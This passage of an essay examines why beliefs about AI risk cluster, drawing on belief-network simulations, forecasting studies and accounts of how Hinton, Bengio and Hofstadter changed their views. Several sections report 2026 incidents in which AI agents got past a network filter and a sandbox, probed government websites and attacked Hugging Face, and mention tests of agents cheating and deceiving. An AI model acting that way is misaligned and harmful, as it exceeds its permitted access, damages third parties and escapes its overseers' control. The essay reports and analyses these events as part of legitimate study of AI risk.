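risk = P(hard) × P(failure if hard) + P(easy) × P(failure if easy)

Suppose people who trust institutions put the chance of failure at 5% if alignment is easy, and people who distrust them put it at 30%. For someone who thinks alignment is probably easy but distrusts institutions, the overall estimate rises from 16% to 40%. For someone who thinks alignment is probably hard but trusts institutions, it rises only from 16% to 17%. A person who distrusts institutions can therefore reach a high estimate without being pessimistic about alignment, and anyone convinced by this argument has a reason to keep the two beliefs separate.

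### The same events, read both ways

Events in September 2026 gave both sides new evidence about institutions. OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced this decision to an agent that had got past a network filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents.

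These events fit James's picture of an immune system, because people noticed a danger and reacted within weeks. They also fit Riley's argument, because the reaction came after the incidents and the companies can abandon commitments that become expensive.

Company leaders have drawn opposite conclusions from similar decisions. Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of a model over safety and security concerns while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. After Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators, coordination between companies and international cooperation. Both men have commercial reasons for their positions, so their conclusions may be weak evidence of what either would think without those reasons.

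None of these steps would count as a "yes" to the 2023 study's questions about government action. The accord doesn't require testing, a company's pause is not an enforced international agreement, and a channel for talks is not an organisation with a budget of at least $20 million. The accord is also weak evidence on its own. If someone thinks a voluntary accord had a 60% chance of appearing if institutions will cope and a 50% chance if they won't, her odds that they will cope should rise by a factor of only 1.2 when she sees it. Seeing whether a company keeps to a pause that hurts its business while a rival carries on would be more informative.

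Incidents like these should also weaken the link between the two beliefs. An agent getting around its restrictions suggests that alignment is harder, while a quick pause in response is evidence that institutions are more responsive. Someone who considered the two questions separately could become more worried about alignment and less worried about institutions after the same incident.

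## Social influence or internal coherence

Someone who takes her views on alignment and on governments from the same trusted friends may never consider the two questions separately. Converse thought that most people acquire their belief systems as packages in this way. Or she may build the package herself by revising beliefs that don't fit together. Either process would make answers correlate in a survey, but copying can bundle unrelated beliefs, while coherence should bundle only those that people see as connected.

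### How unrelated beliefs end up together

People associate mostly with others like themselves, and they influence one another. *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?* (Daniel DellaPosta, Yongren Shi and Michael Macy, 2015) argues that these two tendencies are enough to explain why Americans' politics predict their lifestyles. Suppose slightly more liberals than conservatives happen to drink lattes. A liberal has mostly liberal friends, so she is more likely to pick up the habit than a conservative is. Latte-drinking liberals then have two things in common, which draws them closer together and strengthens the link between coffee and politics.

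A community that forms around one belief about AI could acquire others in the same way. If researchers who think alignment is hard start meeting, and a few popular members also expect human-level AI soon, that expectation may spread through the group without anyone arguing that short timelines make alignment harder.

Packages can form even if people don't choose similar friends. In *Beyond Social Contagion* (2018), Amir Goldberg and Sarah Stein simulated people who notice which behaviours others combine, infer that those behaviours go together, and adjust their own preferences to match. The simulated people come to agree about which behaviours are linked, but some embrace a combination that others reject. Similarly, a reader who often sees the same bloggers predict a fast takeoff and mock regulators may come to associate the two opinions. If she already distrusts regulators, she may start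 to expect a fast takeoff. She would have learned the association from other people but changed her forecast out of a desire for consistency, so this mechanism is partly social and partly a matter of coherence.

### Twenty new issues in ten separate worlds

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested whether social influence can attach new issues to political parties arbitrarily. They asked Democrats and Republicans about 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They randomly divided the 2,271 participants in their first experiment among ten groups, or "worlds". In eight worlds, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement in their own world. In the other two, they answered without this information.

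Influence made the parties disagree more. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was 29 percentage points with influence and 10 without it. But which party favored a statement varied between worlds. For 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Between any two worlds with influence, the parties swapped sides on a statement 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

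The bundles were just as arbitrary. Of the 190 possible pairs of statements, 129 had a statistically significant correlation in at least one world with influence, but the correlations in one world explained on average only 3% of the variation in those of another. In two of the worlds, for example, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely than others to think that life will be better in 100 years, but in a third they were more likely to think so.

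These differences depended largely on who happened to answer first. The party gap among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap in the worlds without influence predicted the later gap less well, with a correlation reported as 0.18 in one part of the paper and 0.43 in another.

The design made early accidents hard to reverse. Participants learned which party was ahead but not by how much, so a lead among ten people looked the same as a lead among two hundred. Macy and colleagues defend this as realistic because people usually know which party supports a policy without knowing the exact numbers.

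Influence was weaker in a second experiment, with 2,310 people. Before giving their own opinions, participants had to choose an explanation for their party's position and then predict, for a chance to win $100, which party would be more likely to agree. In the worlds with influence, 38% of the predictions contradicted what participants had just seen. The gap in the worlds without influence now predicted the final result better than the first ten people did, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.42. The researchers think that explaining a position made people pay more attention to the statement itself.

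If so, arbitrary bundles should be weaker among people who spend their time examining reasons, as many AI risk researchers do. The cruxes of AI risk also bear somewhat on one another, unlike opinions about robot lawyers and cryptocurrencies. The experiments are good evidence that social influence can bundle beliefs that have little to do with one another, but the AI risk bundle could have formed in other ways.

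### An update rule with both forces

*Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (Seckin, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2026) combines social influence and internal coherence in a simulation. In the model, a belief is a link between two concepts, with a strength from −1 to +1. Each person permanently supports one of two groups (+1) and opposes the other (−1), and all other links start near zero. Three concepts are coherent if the product of the three links between them is positive. For example, it is coherent to dislike a group, think that the group likes lattes, and dislike lattes.

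An invented reader, Maya, shows how this could work for AI. She opposes a group called the sceptics (−1) and believes that Alice is one of them (0.8). She has no feelings about Alice and no opinion on whether takeoff will be slow. A single step of the simulation then goes as follows:

1. Maya hears from Alice, whose own link to slow takeoff is 0.9. Maya's belief about Alice and slow takeoff moves towards that figure by α times the difference, where α is the strength of social influence. If α is 1, it goes from 0 to 0.9.
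2. The model picks a related belief for Maya to adjust, by taking two random steps through her network that favour strong links. Here the steps lead from slow takeoff to Alice and then to the sceptics, so Maya adjusts her link between the sceptics and slow takeoff.
3. That link changes by β/n × Σ b(x,z)b(y,z). Here β is the strength of the drive for coherence, n is the number of sets of three concepts in her network, x and y are the two concepts she is linking, and z is each other concept in turn. With four concepts (Maya, Alice, the sceptics and slow takeoff), n is 4. If β is 1, the change is (0.8 × 0.9 + (−1) × 0)/4 = 0.18.
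4. The model also adds a little random noise to both changes and keeps every belief between −1 and +1.

Maya now thinks that sceptics tend to believe in slow takeoff. The next time someone mentions slow takeoff, she may adjust her own opinion of it by (−1 × 0.18 + 0 × 0.9)/4 = −0.045. She has begun to doubt it because of who believes in it, although nobody has given her an argument against it. One such change is smaller than the noise, but many in the same direction add up.

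Seckin and colleagues ran the model for 2.5 million steps with 100 simulated people, who talked to members of both groups. The groups ended up with nearly opposite opinions of lattes. Most people also liked members of their own group and disliked members of the other, which the researchers call affective polarization.

The split over lattes requires both social influence and a drive for coherence. If β is zero, the split doesn't appear, however strong social influence is. If β is above zero, the groups divide only when α is above 0.5; otherwise, people form strong opinions unrelated to their group. Raising β too far weakens the division because people settle their beliefs before they learn who belongs to which group.

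Unlike the people in the model, AI researchers can check their beliefs against reality and change their loyalties, and many may not see themselves as on either side.

### Coherence limits the packages and copying picks one

Rodriguez, Bollen and Ahn (2015), in *Collective Dynamics of Belief Evolution under Cognitive Coherence and Social Conformity*, studied a similar model with 10,000 people. Each person has five concepts and therefore ten links, and every link is either positive or negative. A person hears one of a neighbour's beliefs and calculates what accepting it would do to

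H = J × incoherence + I × disagreement with neighbours

where J is the weight on coherence and I is the weight on peer influence. She accepts the belief if H falls. If H would rise by ΔH, she still accepts with a probability of exp(−ΔH/T), where T is how susceptible she is to beliefs that don't suit her.

Ten links can combine in 1,024 ways, but only 16 of these are fully coherent. Coherence therefore rules out more than 98% of the possible packages without favouring any of the remaining 16. Which one a person ends up with depends on where she started and whom she talks to.

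As I increases, the population moves towards consensus. As J increases, people tend to keep their current beliefs, because switching from one coherent set of beliefs to another means passing through incoherent ones. When the two forces are similar in strength, two large belief systems often coexist, even after hundreds of billions of steps.

Coherence also helps a package of beliefs spread. Rodriguez and colleagues added "zealots" to their model, who try to convert others but never change their own minds. Converting everyone took only a little over half as many zealots when their package was highly coherent, because converts were less likely to abandon it. So even if most people copied their views on AI risk from others, coherence might still explain why those particular views survived.

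*Interplay between consensus and coherence in a model of interacting opinions* (Battiston, Cairoli and colleagues, 2015) models a population that the mass media push in opposite directions on two topics. Suppose the media say that AI is advancing quickly but that alignment is easy. While people care little about coherence, everyone believes both claims. Once they care enough, they suddenly switch to giving either two worried answers or two unworried ones. Everyone takes the side the media push harder, or the population splits evenly if the pushes are equally strong. As in the single-person model, the change shows hysteresis. But the researchers decided in advance that the two answers should match, so the model can't explain why people would see a worried and an unworried answer as inconsistent.

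Noah Friedkin and colleagues made such connections explicit in *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints* (2016). In their model, people repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to, work out what these imply for related beliefs, and keep some attachment to their original opinions. If Maya's friends persuade her that takeoff will be fast, her own reasoning may then make her more worried about alignment, even if her friends never mention alignment.

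People can also conform to opinions that others don't hold. In *Networks of Beliefs* (2025), Jonas Dalege, Mirta Galesic and Henrik Olsson distinguish conflicts among a person's own beliefs, between her beliefs and what she thinks others believe, and between what she thinks others believe and what they actually believe. She is bothered by the conflicts she pays attention to. A new safety researcher who assumes all her colleagues have short timelines may shorten her own to match, even if half of them privately disagree.

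### When trusted experts change their minds

The 2023 forecasting study has some of the best evidence on social influence among people who have thought hard about AI risk. For the concerned participants and the sceptics alike, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether experts like themselves would change their minds. However, its informativeness was only 2.43% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 1.15% for the median sceptic.

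These percentages are small partly because a change of mind seemed unlikely. The median concerned participant saw a 20% chance that at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates, and the median sceptic saw a 5% chance that the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. If it happened, though, the effect would be large:

| Event | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
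|---|---|---|
| Before either event | 25% | 0.1% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | 28% | 1% |

Most of the sceptics were superforecasters themselves, so they were partly predicting their own future opinions.

Deference of this kind can be reasonable. A careful expert who changes her mind has probably seen new evidence, and someone who trusts her judgment can change their own view without seeing it. Deference can also be conformity, when people agree with colleagues in order to belong. Rosenberg and colleagues think reasonable deference is the more likely explanation, but they leave separating the two to future work.

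The concerned group's estimates slightly favour the first explanation. A participant who only wanted to stay in line with the alignment researchers would halve her estimate when they halved theirs, from 25% to 12.5%. The group's median would fall further, to 6%, which suggests that participants expected very good news to be behind such a change. But the researchers might more than halve their estimates, and participants spent only about ten minutes on the question.

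An experiment could separate the two better by showing participants the experts' reasons. Once a participant has read and understood the new evidence, she should give much less weight to the fact that it persuaded an expert. If she still moves towards the experts' view after finding their reasons weak, or moves further when her colleagues can see her answer, she is probably conforming.

### Counting one source many times

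Deferring to experts misleads people when they treat experts who share a source as independent. Suppose five experts become more worried, and someone who puts the risk at 1% treats each change as evidence that doubles the odds. Her estimate rises to 24%. If all five changed their minds because of the same paper, she has counted that paper five times, and 2% would be closer to the right answer.

More generally, if experts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth

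n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth 1.7, and a hundred are worth just under two.

The experts may also be deferring to one another. Galesic and Stein (2017), in *Statistical Physics Models of Belief Dynamics*, simulated people who each follow one chosen expert. Sometimes A follows B, B follows C and C follows A. Everyone in such a loop eventually agrees, but what they agree on depends on their starting beliefs and on chance. An outsider could easily mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

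Shared sources can also produce nearly meaningless links between survey answers. Suppose ten writers choose their answers to two unrelated questions at random, and each has 100 readers who adopt both answers. Across the 1,000 readers, the two answers will typically have a correlation of about 0.3 in one direction or the other. This would be highly significant in a standard test, which treats the responses as 1,000 independent opinions when there are only ten. The same problem could affect Field's network, where links start at 0.25, if many respondents took their views from a few well-known people.

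### Communities that work on AI risk

Many people who work on AI safety know one another, read the same forums and apply to the same funders. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For instance, someone may discover arguments about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from people who accept them, and then write for the same forum. Beliefs could plausibly spread together this way, but the study analyses institutions and doesn't measure how much anyone's beliefs changed.

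Members have noticed the effect themselves. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the 2022 tournament, said he had spent so long on the forum LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype (quoted in Rosenberg et al.). He felt unprepared to argue with them. In the 2023 study, the sceptic Blake complained that the concerned side spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity".

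The organisers found the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Their 11 opinions were therefore probably less independent than those of 11 strangers. The superforecasters had also influenced one another, since they had debated the same questions together in the 2022 tournament.

The two groups barely moved closer during eight weeks of discussion, which suggests that people don't simply drift towards whoever they talk to. Dislike of the other side doesn't seem to be the main reason, since seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. But the median concerned participant spent only about four hours a week on the project, and presumably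 saw the same friends and colleagues the rest of the time.

Communities also attract people who already agree with them. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous has a reason to apply for a job in AI safety, so safety researchers may have differed from everyone else before any of them met.

### How to tell the accounts apart

One test is whether communities that have little contact form the same bundles. Arbitrary bundles should differ between communities, as they did between the worlds in Macy's experiments, while bundles held together by reasons should be similar everywhere. However, a trait such as trust in theory could also produce similar bundles. In AI Impacts' first survey, reported by Katja Grace and colleagues in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Asian researchers expected human-level AI in 30 years and North Americans in 74. That is a regional difference on one answer,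 and the test requires comparing which answers go together in each place. In the World Values Survey, optimism about science didn't go with favourable views of AI everywhere, which suggests that links between beliefs may vary, but it had no question about catastrophe.

Beliefs with little bearing on one another are also informative, because coherence gives people no reason to bundle them. Whether AI systems have a welfare that matters, for example, barely affects whether they are dangerous. In Field's survey, safety researchers agreed with the statement about AI welfare more strongly than academics did. The belief may have spread through the safety community in the way lattes spread among liberals, or the community may attract people who already care about such questions. With so few safety researchers in the sample, the difference could also be due to chance. The statement correlated only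 weakly with the others, which suggests that it isn't part of the wider bundle.

The order in which beliefs change could also help distinguish coherence from social influence. If people are keeping their beliefs coherent, a change of mind about takeoff should come first, followed by changes in the beliefs that depend on it. If they are copying others, a new friend or favourite writer should come first, and several beliefs should then change together, including unrelated ones. The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. The *AI 2027* team, for instance, changed its timelines but not its view of alignment. The 2023 study compared participants' overall risk estimates before and after the project, which doesn't show the order in which their other beliefs changed.

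Researchers have already used repeated surveys for this kind of work. Galesic and Stein tested their models on 80 residents of a student dormitory during the 2008 US presidential election and on 94 people recruited online during the 2016 primaries. Simple rules about whom people listen to predicted, to some extent, how their beliefs would change. A similar study of AI researchers would have to record what each person believes and whom they talk to and read.

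The most direct test of social influence would be to follow people as they change jobs or peers, but none of the surveys of AI experts described so far did this. Researchers could survey everyone who applies to a fellowship with more good applicants than places, survey them again a year later, and compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. This would be better than just comparing people before and after they join a safety organisation, because they may have applied when their views were already shifting.

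Even if the fellows became more worried, they might have learned good arguments rather than conformed. The researchers could also ask about subjects that the fellowship never covered but that most of its staff agreed on. If the fellows moved towards the staff's views on those subjects too, arguments they heard in the programme probably wouldn't explain the change.

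## Researchers who changed their view of AI risk after 2022

No study has followed AI experts closely enough to show their beliefs changing one at a time. But several famous researchers became much more worried about AI between late 2022 and mid-2023 and have described how it happened. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI systems, and Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, machines and self-reference.

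Their accounts offer a rough test of three explanations for why someone's whole view might change:

- One root belief changed, and others followed because they depended on it. The root belief should change first, and beliefs that don't depend on it should stay the same.
- The evidence passed a threshold. Contrary evidence should have little effect for years, and then most of the person's beliefs should change together. Because of hysteresis, they shouldn't change back if the evidence weakens a little.
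- The person's job or associates changed. The new job or friends should come before the new beliefs, and the person should pick up some unrelated opinions as well.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton said in The Spectator's *We may be history* (2023) that for 49 of the 50 years he worked on AI, he believed brains were better than the machines that imitated them. He had worried about autonomous weapons and people using AI to spread fake news, but had "always kind of ignored" the possibility that AI might wipe out humanity, because the benefits looked certain and the risks distant.

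Two observations changed Geoffrey Hinton's mind. PaLM, a language model at Google, could explain why a joke was funny, which shocked him. He also realised that thousands of copies of a model can run at once and immediately share whatever any of them learns, whereas people teach one another slowly. He concluded that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence. He had expected human-level AI to take up to 50 years, but now thought it might take between 5 and 20, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

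In the same 2023 interviews, he gave a version of the instrumental convergence argument and expected AI systems to seek power. He added that if several such systems compete, the one that makes the most copies of itself will replace the rest, and that being nice to people may not help it do so. He saw no chance of a pause in development because he thought China wouldn't join one.

However, he didn't say that he had ever believed the opposite about goals or governments. He may always have thought that a machine more intelligent than people would be dangerous, without expecting to see one. In that case only one belief changed, and his other beliefs became relevant as a result.

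Hinton's accounts of how quickly he changed his views differ. TIME's *Geoffrey Hinton* describes a "slow eureka moment" lasting through February 2023, but Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, quotes him as saying that he "suddenly switched" his views. Either way, he changed them before he left Google in May. He gave three reasons for leaving: at 75 he found technical work harder, he wanted to praise Google without seeming biased, and he thought anyone who works for a company censors themselves. He already had worried associates, including Ilya Sutskever, a former student who was then chief scientist at OpenAI. Hinton talked with him regularly and described him as "quite concerned".

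When the Spectator's interviewer pressed him for a number, he justified his well-known estimate of 50% with what he admitted was a very sloppy version of an argument by the philosopher Pascal: someone who understands very little about two alternatives should give each a 50% chance. He didn't reach the estimate by adding up answers to the cruxes.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio gives the fullest account in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He used to think that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he based other beliefs on that timeline. He thought AI that distant would probably work differently from current systems, so nobody could yet design safety measures for it. He also expected society to enjoy many benefits from AI long before facing any threat.

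Bengio already knew the case for worrying. He had read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood its argument about misalignment. It didn't shake his belief that AI research was on a good course. His views changed only after he saw what new systems could do, roughly in this order:

1. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes.
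2. GPT-4 was better at deliberate reasoning, probably without any fundamentally new design. Bengio was already working on a method that might supply what was still missing. He now gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.
3. He accepted Hinton's argument that a machine built on the same principles as human intelligence would soon surpass people, because computers exchange information so much faster. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second.
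4. He realised that someone could cheaply turn a chatbot into a tool for causing harm, or into an agent that pursues goals on the internet, as a program called AutoGPT had illustrated.
5. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

His view of timelines therefore changed first, then his view of goal-directedness, and finally his view of alignment. His view of institutions seems to have changed least. He had helped write a declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018 and already favoured regulation, although he came to think that much bigger changes were necessary.

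Bengio says his concern grew gradually over the winter and spring of 2023. He says he had been "looking the other way" earlier because researchers like to think their work does good, and accepting the danger meant asking whether he had spent his career contributing to something destructive. It was easier to find comfort in reassuring arguments. He thought about his young grandchild, and on some days he wished he could brush the subject aside. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he would really like someone to convince him there is no need to worry.

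These obstacles might explain why other researchers haven't become worried, but they are not evidence that the worry is justified. A researcher who has changed his mind also has a reason to blame his old opinion on bias. Bengio admits that biases probably still affect him, and warns people on both sides against overconfidence. He compares the debate to machine learning, where models trained on the same data can make very different predictions about cases the data don't cover. He recommends giving some weight to every view that fits the facts, instead of choosing one.

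He also argues that AI researchers, who are used to running controlled experiments, have to reason about this subject more like social scientists, because nobody has experience with machines more capable than people. If this attitude to evidence was new for him, it may have resulted from his worry rather than caused it.

### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. He came to see computers as extremely rigid and thought it would take hundreds of years for one to come close to a human mind. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview from June 2023, he described losing this belief as computers beat the best players at chess and later at Go, then improved at translation, and finally could answer difficult questions and write poetry. He called the experience traumatic because some of his "most core beliefs about the world"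 were collapsing. When people asked how soon machines would overtake humans, part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

Douglas Hofstadter's doubts were old, although he sounded as if everything had changed at once. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which did little except play chess, proved him wrong when it beat the world champion in 1997. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he was terrified, according to the 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of his. Yet in public he energetically criticised early GPT models, as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* points out, and sceptics cited him as an authority.

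His worries in 2014 also had little to do with AI systems seizing power. He was afraid that simple programs would compose music as moving as Chopin's, which would make human creativity seem shallow. By 2023 he thought it conceivable, though not clear, that AI would destroy humanity. He still talked mostly about machines leaving people behind and becoming as incomprehensible to them as people are to cockroaches. He said this might be all right if it took hundreds of years, so the speed of the change matters a great deal to him, but he said almost nothing about alignment.

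Hofstadter's change of view was also partial in that he still warned, around the time of the podcast, that it is a "deep mistake" to treat language models as reliable authorities (The Decoder, *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth*, 2023). This warning is compatible with his new view, because a system can be unreliable now and surpass people later.

### People who held firm or became less worried

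Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has seen the same progress in AI and knows their arguments. In October 2026 he still had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). By then he had left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist and started a company called AMI Labs. His view stayed the same after the move, although he had a professional interest in building AI in both jobs.

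Mitchell's case is an equally good test of social influence. She had heard Hofstadter's fears in private for years, and the 2014 meeting made her wonder whether she had underestimated AI. But in 2023 she argued in *Science* that language models still weren't intelligent, and attributed much of their apparent success to flawed tests and shortcuts.

Other people have become less worried, but their views have changed less dramatically. Three concerned forecasters lowered their estimates when governments began to pay attention to AI. They had changed their minds about one crux, institutional competence, and all three remained concerned.

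### After the incidents of summer 2026

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people who had disagreed for years each found support in the attack for what they already thought.

Bengio called the attack "deeply concerning" and a wake-up call. He said controlled tests had for months shown AI agents cheating and deceiving people to achieve goals nobody intended, and that this was a real-world case. The Indian Express article *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* also reports a reply from Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. She considers it a category error to call an agent reckless, because software has no purposes beyond those its developers built in through instructions, incentives and tests. She therefore sees the attack as evidence of poor safety work at the company. The main remedy is alignment research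 if the agent is the problem, but compulsory testing, incident reports and legal liability if the company is.

Constantin (2026) reports in *I think he’s completely deluded* that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test their agents. The title quotes LeCun's opinion of Dario Amodei. *Está delirando*, published by El Destape, reports that he said the agents had done what their designers built them to do, and that better security would have prevented the attack. He was more worried that big companies would use fear of AI to shape regulations that keep out new competitors. He may be right, but he runs a new competitor himself, so he has a stake in those regulations.

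Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI failed to restrict the agents, which then took a logical route to an outside server. He thinks journalists and researchers panicked because they believed AI companies' stories about how powerful their agents are.

Both sides can accept that the sandbox leaked, which explains how the agents got out but not why they then attacked another company. Anyone who says the agents were just doing their task has to explain why it led to a break-in their developers hadn't wanted. Bengio's side has to show that future agents would get past a properly built sandbox. LeCun has long expected safeguards to keep pace with AI, so he can treat the leak as an ordinary engineering fault.

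Hinton compared the attack to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a Guardian interview in late 2026, he predicted a "Chernobyl" before the end of 2027, such as an AI attack that causes a huge power cut or paralyses the financial system for a week. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* reports that he thinks humanity could recover from such an event and that it might finally make people pay attention. Hinton therefore shares one of the main reasons for optimism among the sceptical forecasters in the 2023 study, who also expected visible harm to provoke a response.

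He doesn't see himself as a doomer, and believes AI could lead to a wonderful future. But according to Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*, he also said the statement in that title might turn out to be true. He wants an independent agency to approve AI models before release, as regulators do for medicines. In 2023 he saw no chance of a pause, but in September 2026 he joined the calls to slow down (WBUR, *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed*, 2026). He may not have changed his mind, because people can call for things they don't expect to happen.

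The heads of AI companies didn't announce that they had changed their views either. Amodei wanted to slow down because AI might outgrow people's ability to understand and control it, an argument about both takeoff speed and alignment. Sam Altman said in September that the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing because the company understands how much responsibility it has. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* quotes this alongside Hinton's reply that he doesn't trust Altman at all.

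### Which explanation fits best

The table compares each person's account with the three explanations.

| Person | A root belief changed | Evidence passed a threshold | Job or associates changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Good fit: his view of digital intelligence changed first | Partial fit: he held one view for decades and changed it within weeks | Poor fit: he left Google afterwards |
| Bengio | Good fit: timelines moved early and alignment late | Partial fit: he resisted for years, then changed over months | Poor fit: his career made changing harder |
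| Hofstadter | Good fit: his view of what computers can do changed, and he said little about alignment | Partial fit: he describes a collapse, but his doubts had grown for decades | Weak fit: Hinton's regrets struck him, but his doubts were older |
| LeCun | Possible: the root belief never changed | Possible: the evidence never reached his threshold | Poor fit: he changed jobs and kept his view |

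LeCun's case doesn't help much to distinguish between the first two explanations, because both allow for people who don't change their views. The other three cases fit the idea of a root belief best, because all three men first changed their minds about what machines can do, and none says that a new argument about alignment started the change.

A change in when someone expects human-level AI to arrive can, by itself, greatly change their estimate of the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving in the next 20 years and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. She puts the risk for that period at about 1%. Then she sees GPT-4 and raises the 5% to 90%, which raises the risk to 18%. Her views on alignment, goals and institutions haven't changed, but to other people she will seem to have joined the opposite camp.

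The same change matters much less over a longer period. If she had given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving this century and now considers it almost certain, her estimate of the risk this century only doubles, from 10% to about 20%. Someone who reasons consistently should therefore have been fairly worried before the change. Before 2023 Bengio thought that human-level AI might be only decades away, and he understood Russell's argument, but he still felt good about his work. A change in timelines can't explain why he wasn't worried then. He says he avoided thinking about the danger.

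This gives the threshold explanation some support, since in the model of linked beliefs extra attention can tip a person to one side. Bengio may have held the pieces of the argument separately until ChatGPT made him think about them every day. However, the model has no timescale, so a jump could take an hour or six months, and his gradual change over two seasons isn't evidence either way. These cases also can't test for hysteresis, because AI has continued to improve since 2023 and none of the three has had to decide what to think after the evidence weakened.

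The third explanation is the weakest account of how the changes began, but it may be better at explaining who speaks out. Hinton thought that employees censor themselves, and if he is right, some researchers at AI companies may have changed their minds without telling anyone.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measures how people who have not spent decades building AI respond to arguments about its risks. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

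About 180 people attended. Before and after the event, they could use their phones to submit anonymous estimates of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after estimates for 89 people. Of these, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, or about a quarter of a unit of log-odds. The shift looks larger in the median, which went from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. People chose from seven wide bands, so a few people moving across a boundary was enough to move the median.

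The effect depended strongly on how much people had already heard or read about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates. Afterwards, the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates, and newcomers gained the most confidence in their answers. Ordinary learning would produce this pattern, because someone who has already heard an argument has less reason to change her mind on hearing it again. The two experts who lowered their estimates may have been persuaded by Kestin's point about language models, but two people are too few to show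 a trend.

Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, and there was no comparison group that attended a different talk. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt they were expected to. Nobody surveyed the audience again, so the change may have faded within days. The survey also had no questions about takeoff, goals or alignment, and respondents had to assume that institutions would do little, so the results can't show whether a change in one belief changed others.

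An hour of argument moved newcomers moderately and experts hardly at all. Russell's book had a similarly small effect on Bengio in 2019. But he later changed his view because a machine did something he had expected to take decades, and the same is true of Hinton and Hofstadter.

### How far to trust these stories

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter are a small sample, and they influenced one another. Bengio credits Hinton with a clear explanation of why digital systems will overtake people, and Hofstadter was struck by an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. If we assume their judgments have a correlation of 0.5, the three count as only one and a half independent cases.

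They are also famous because their reversals were dramatic. Suppose that, of 1,000 leading researchers, ten became much more worried after 2022, ten became much less worried and the rest changed little. Journalists would probably interview the ten warning about the end of humanity, especially any who had helped to invent the technology. Among AI researchers in general, the average estimate of the risk rose only slightly between AI Impacts' last two surveys, though the surveys would have missed any change in the months just after ChatGPT appeared.

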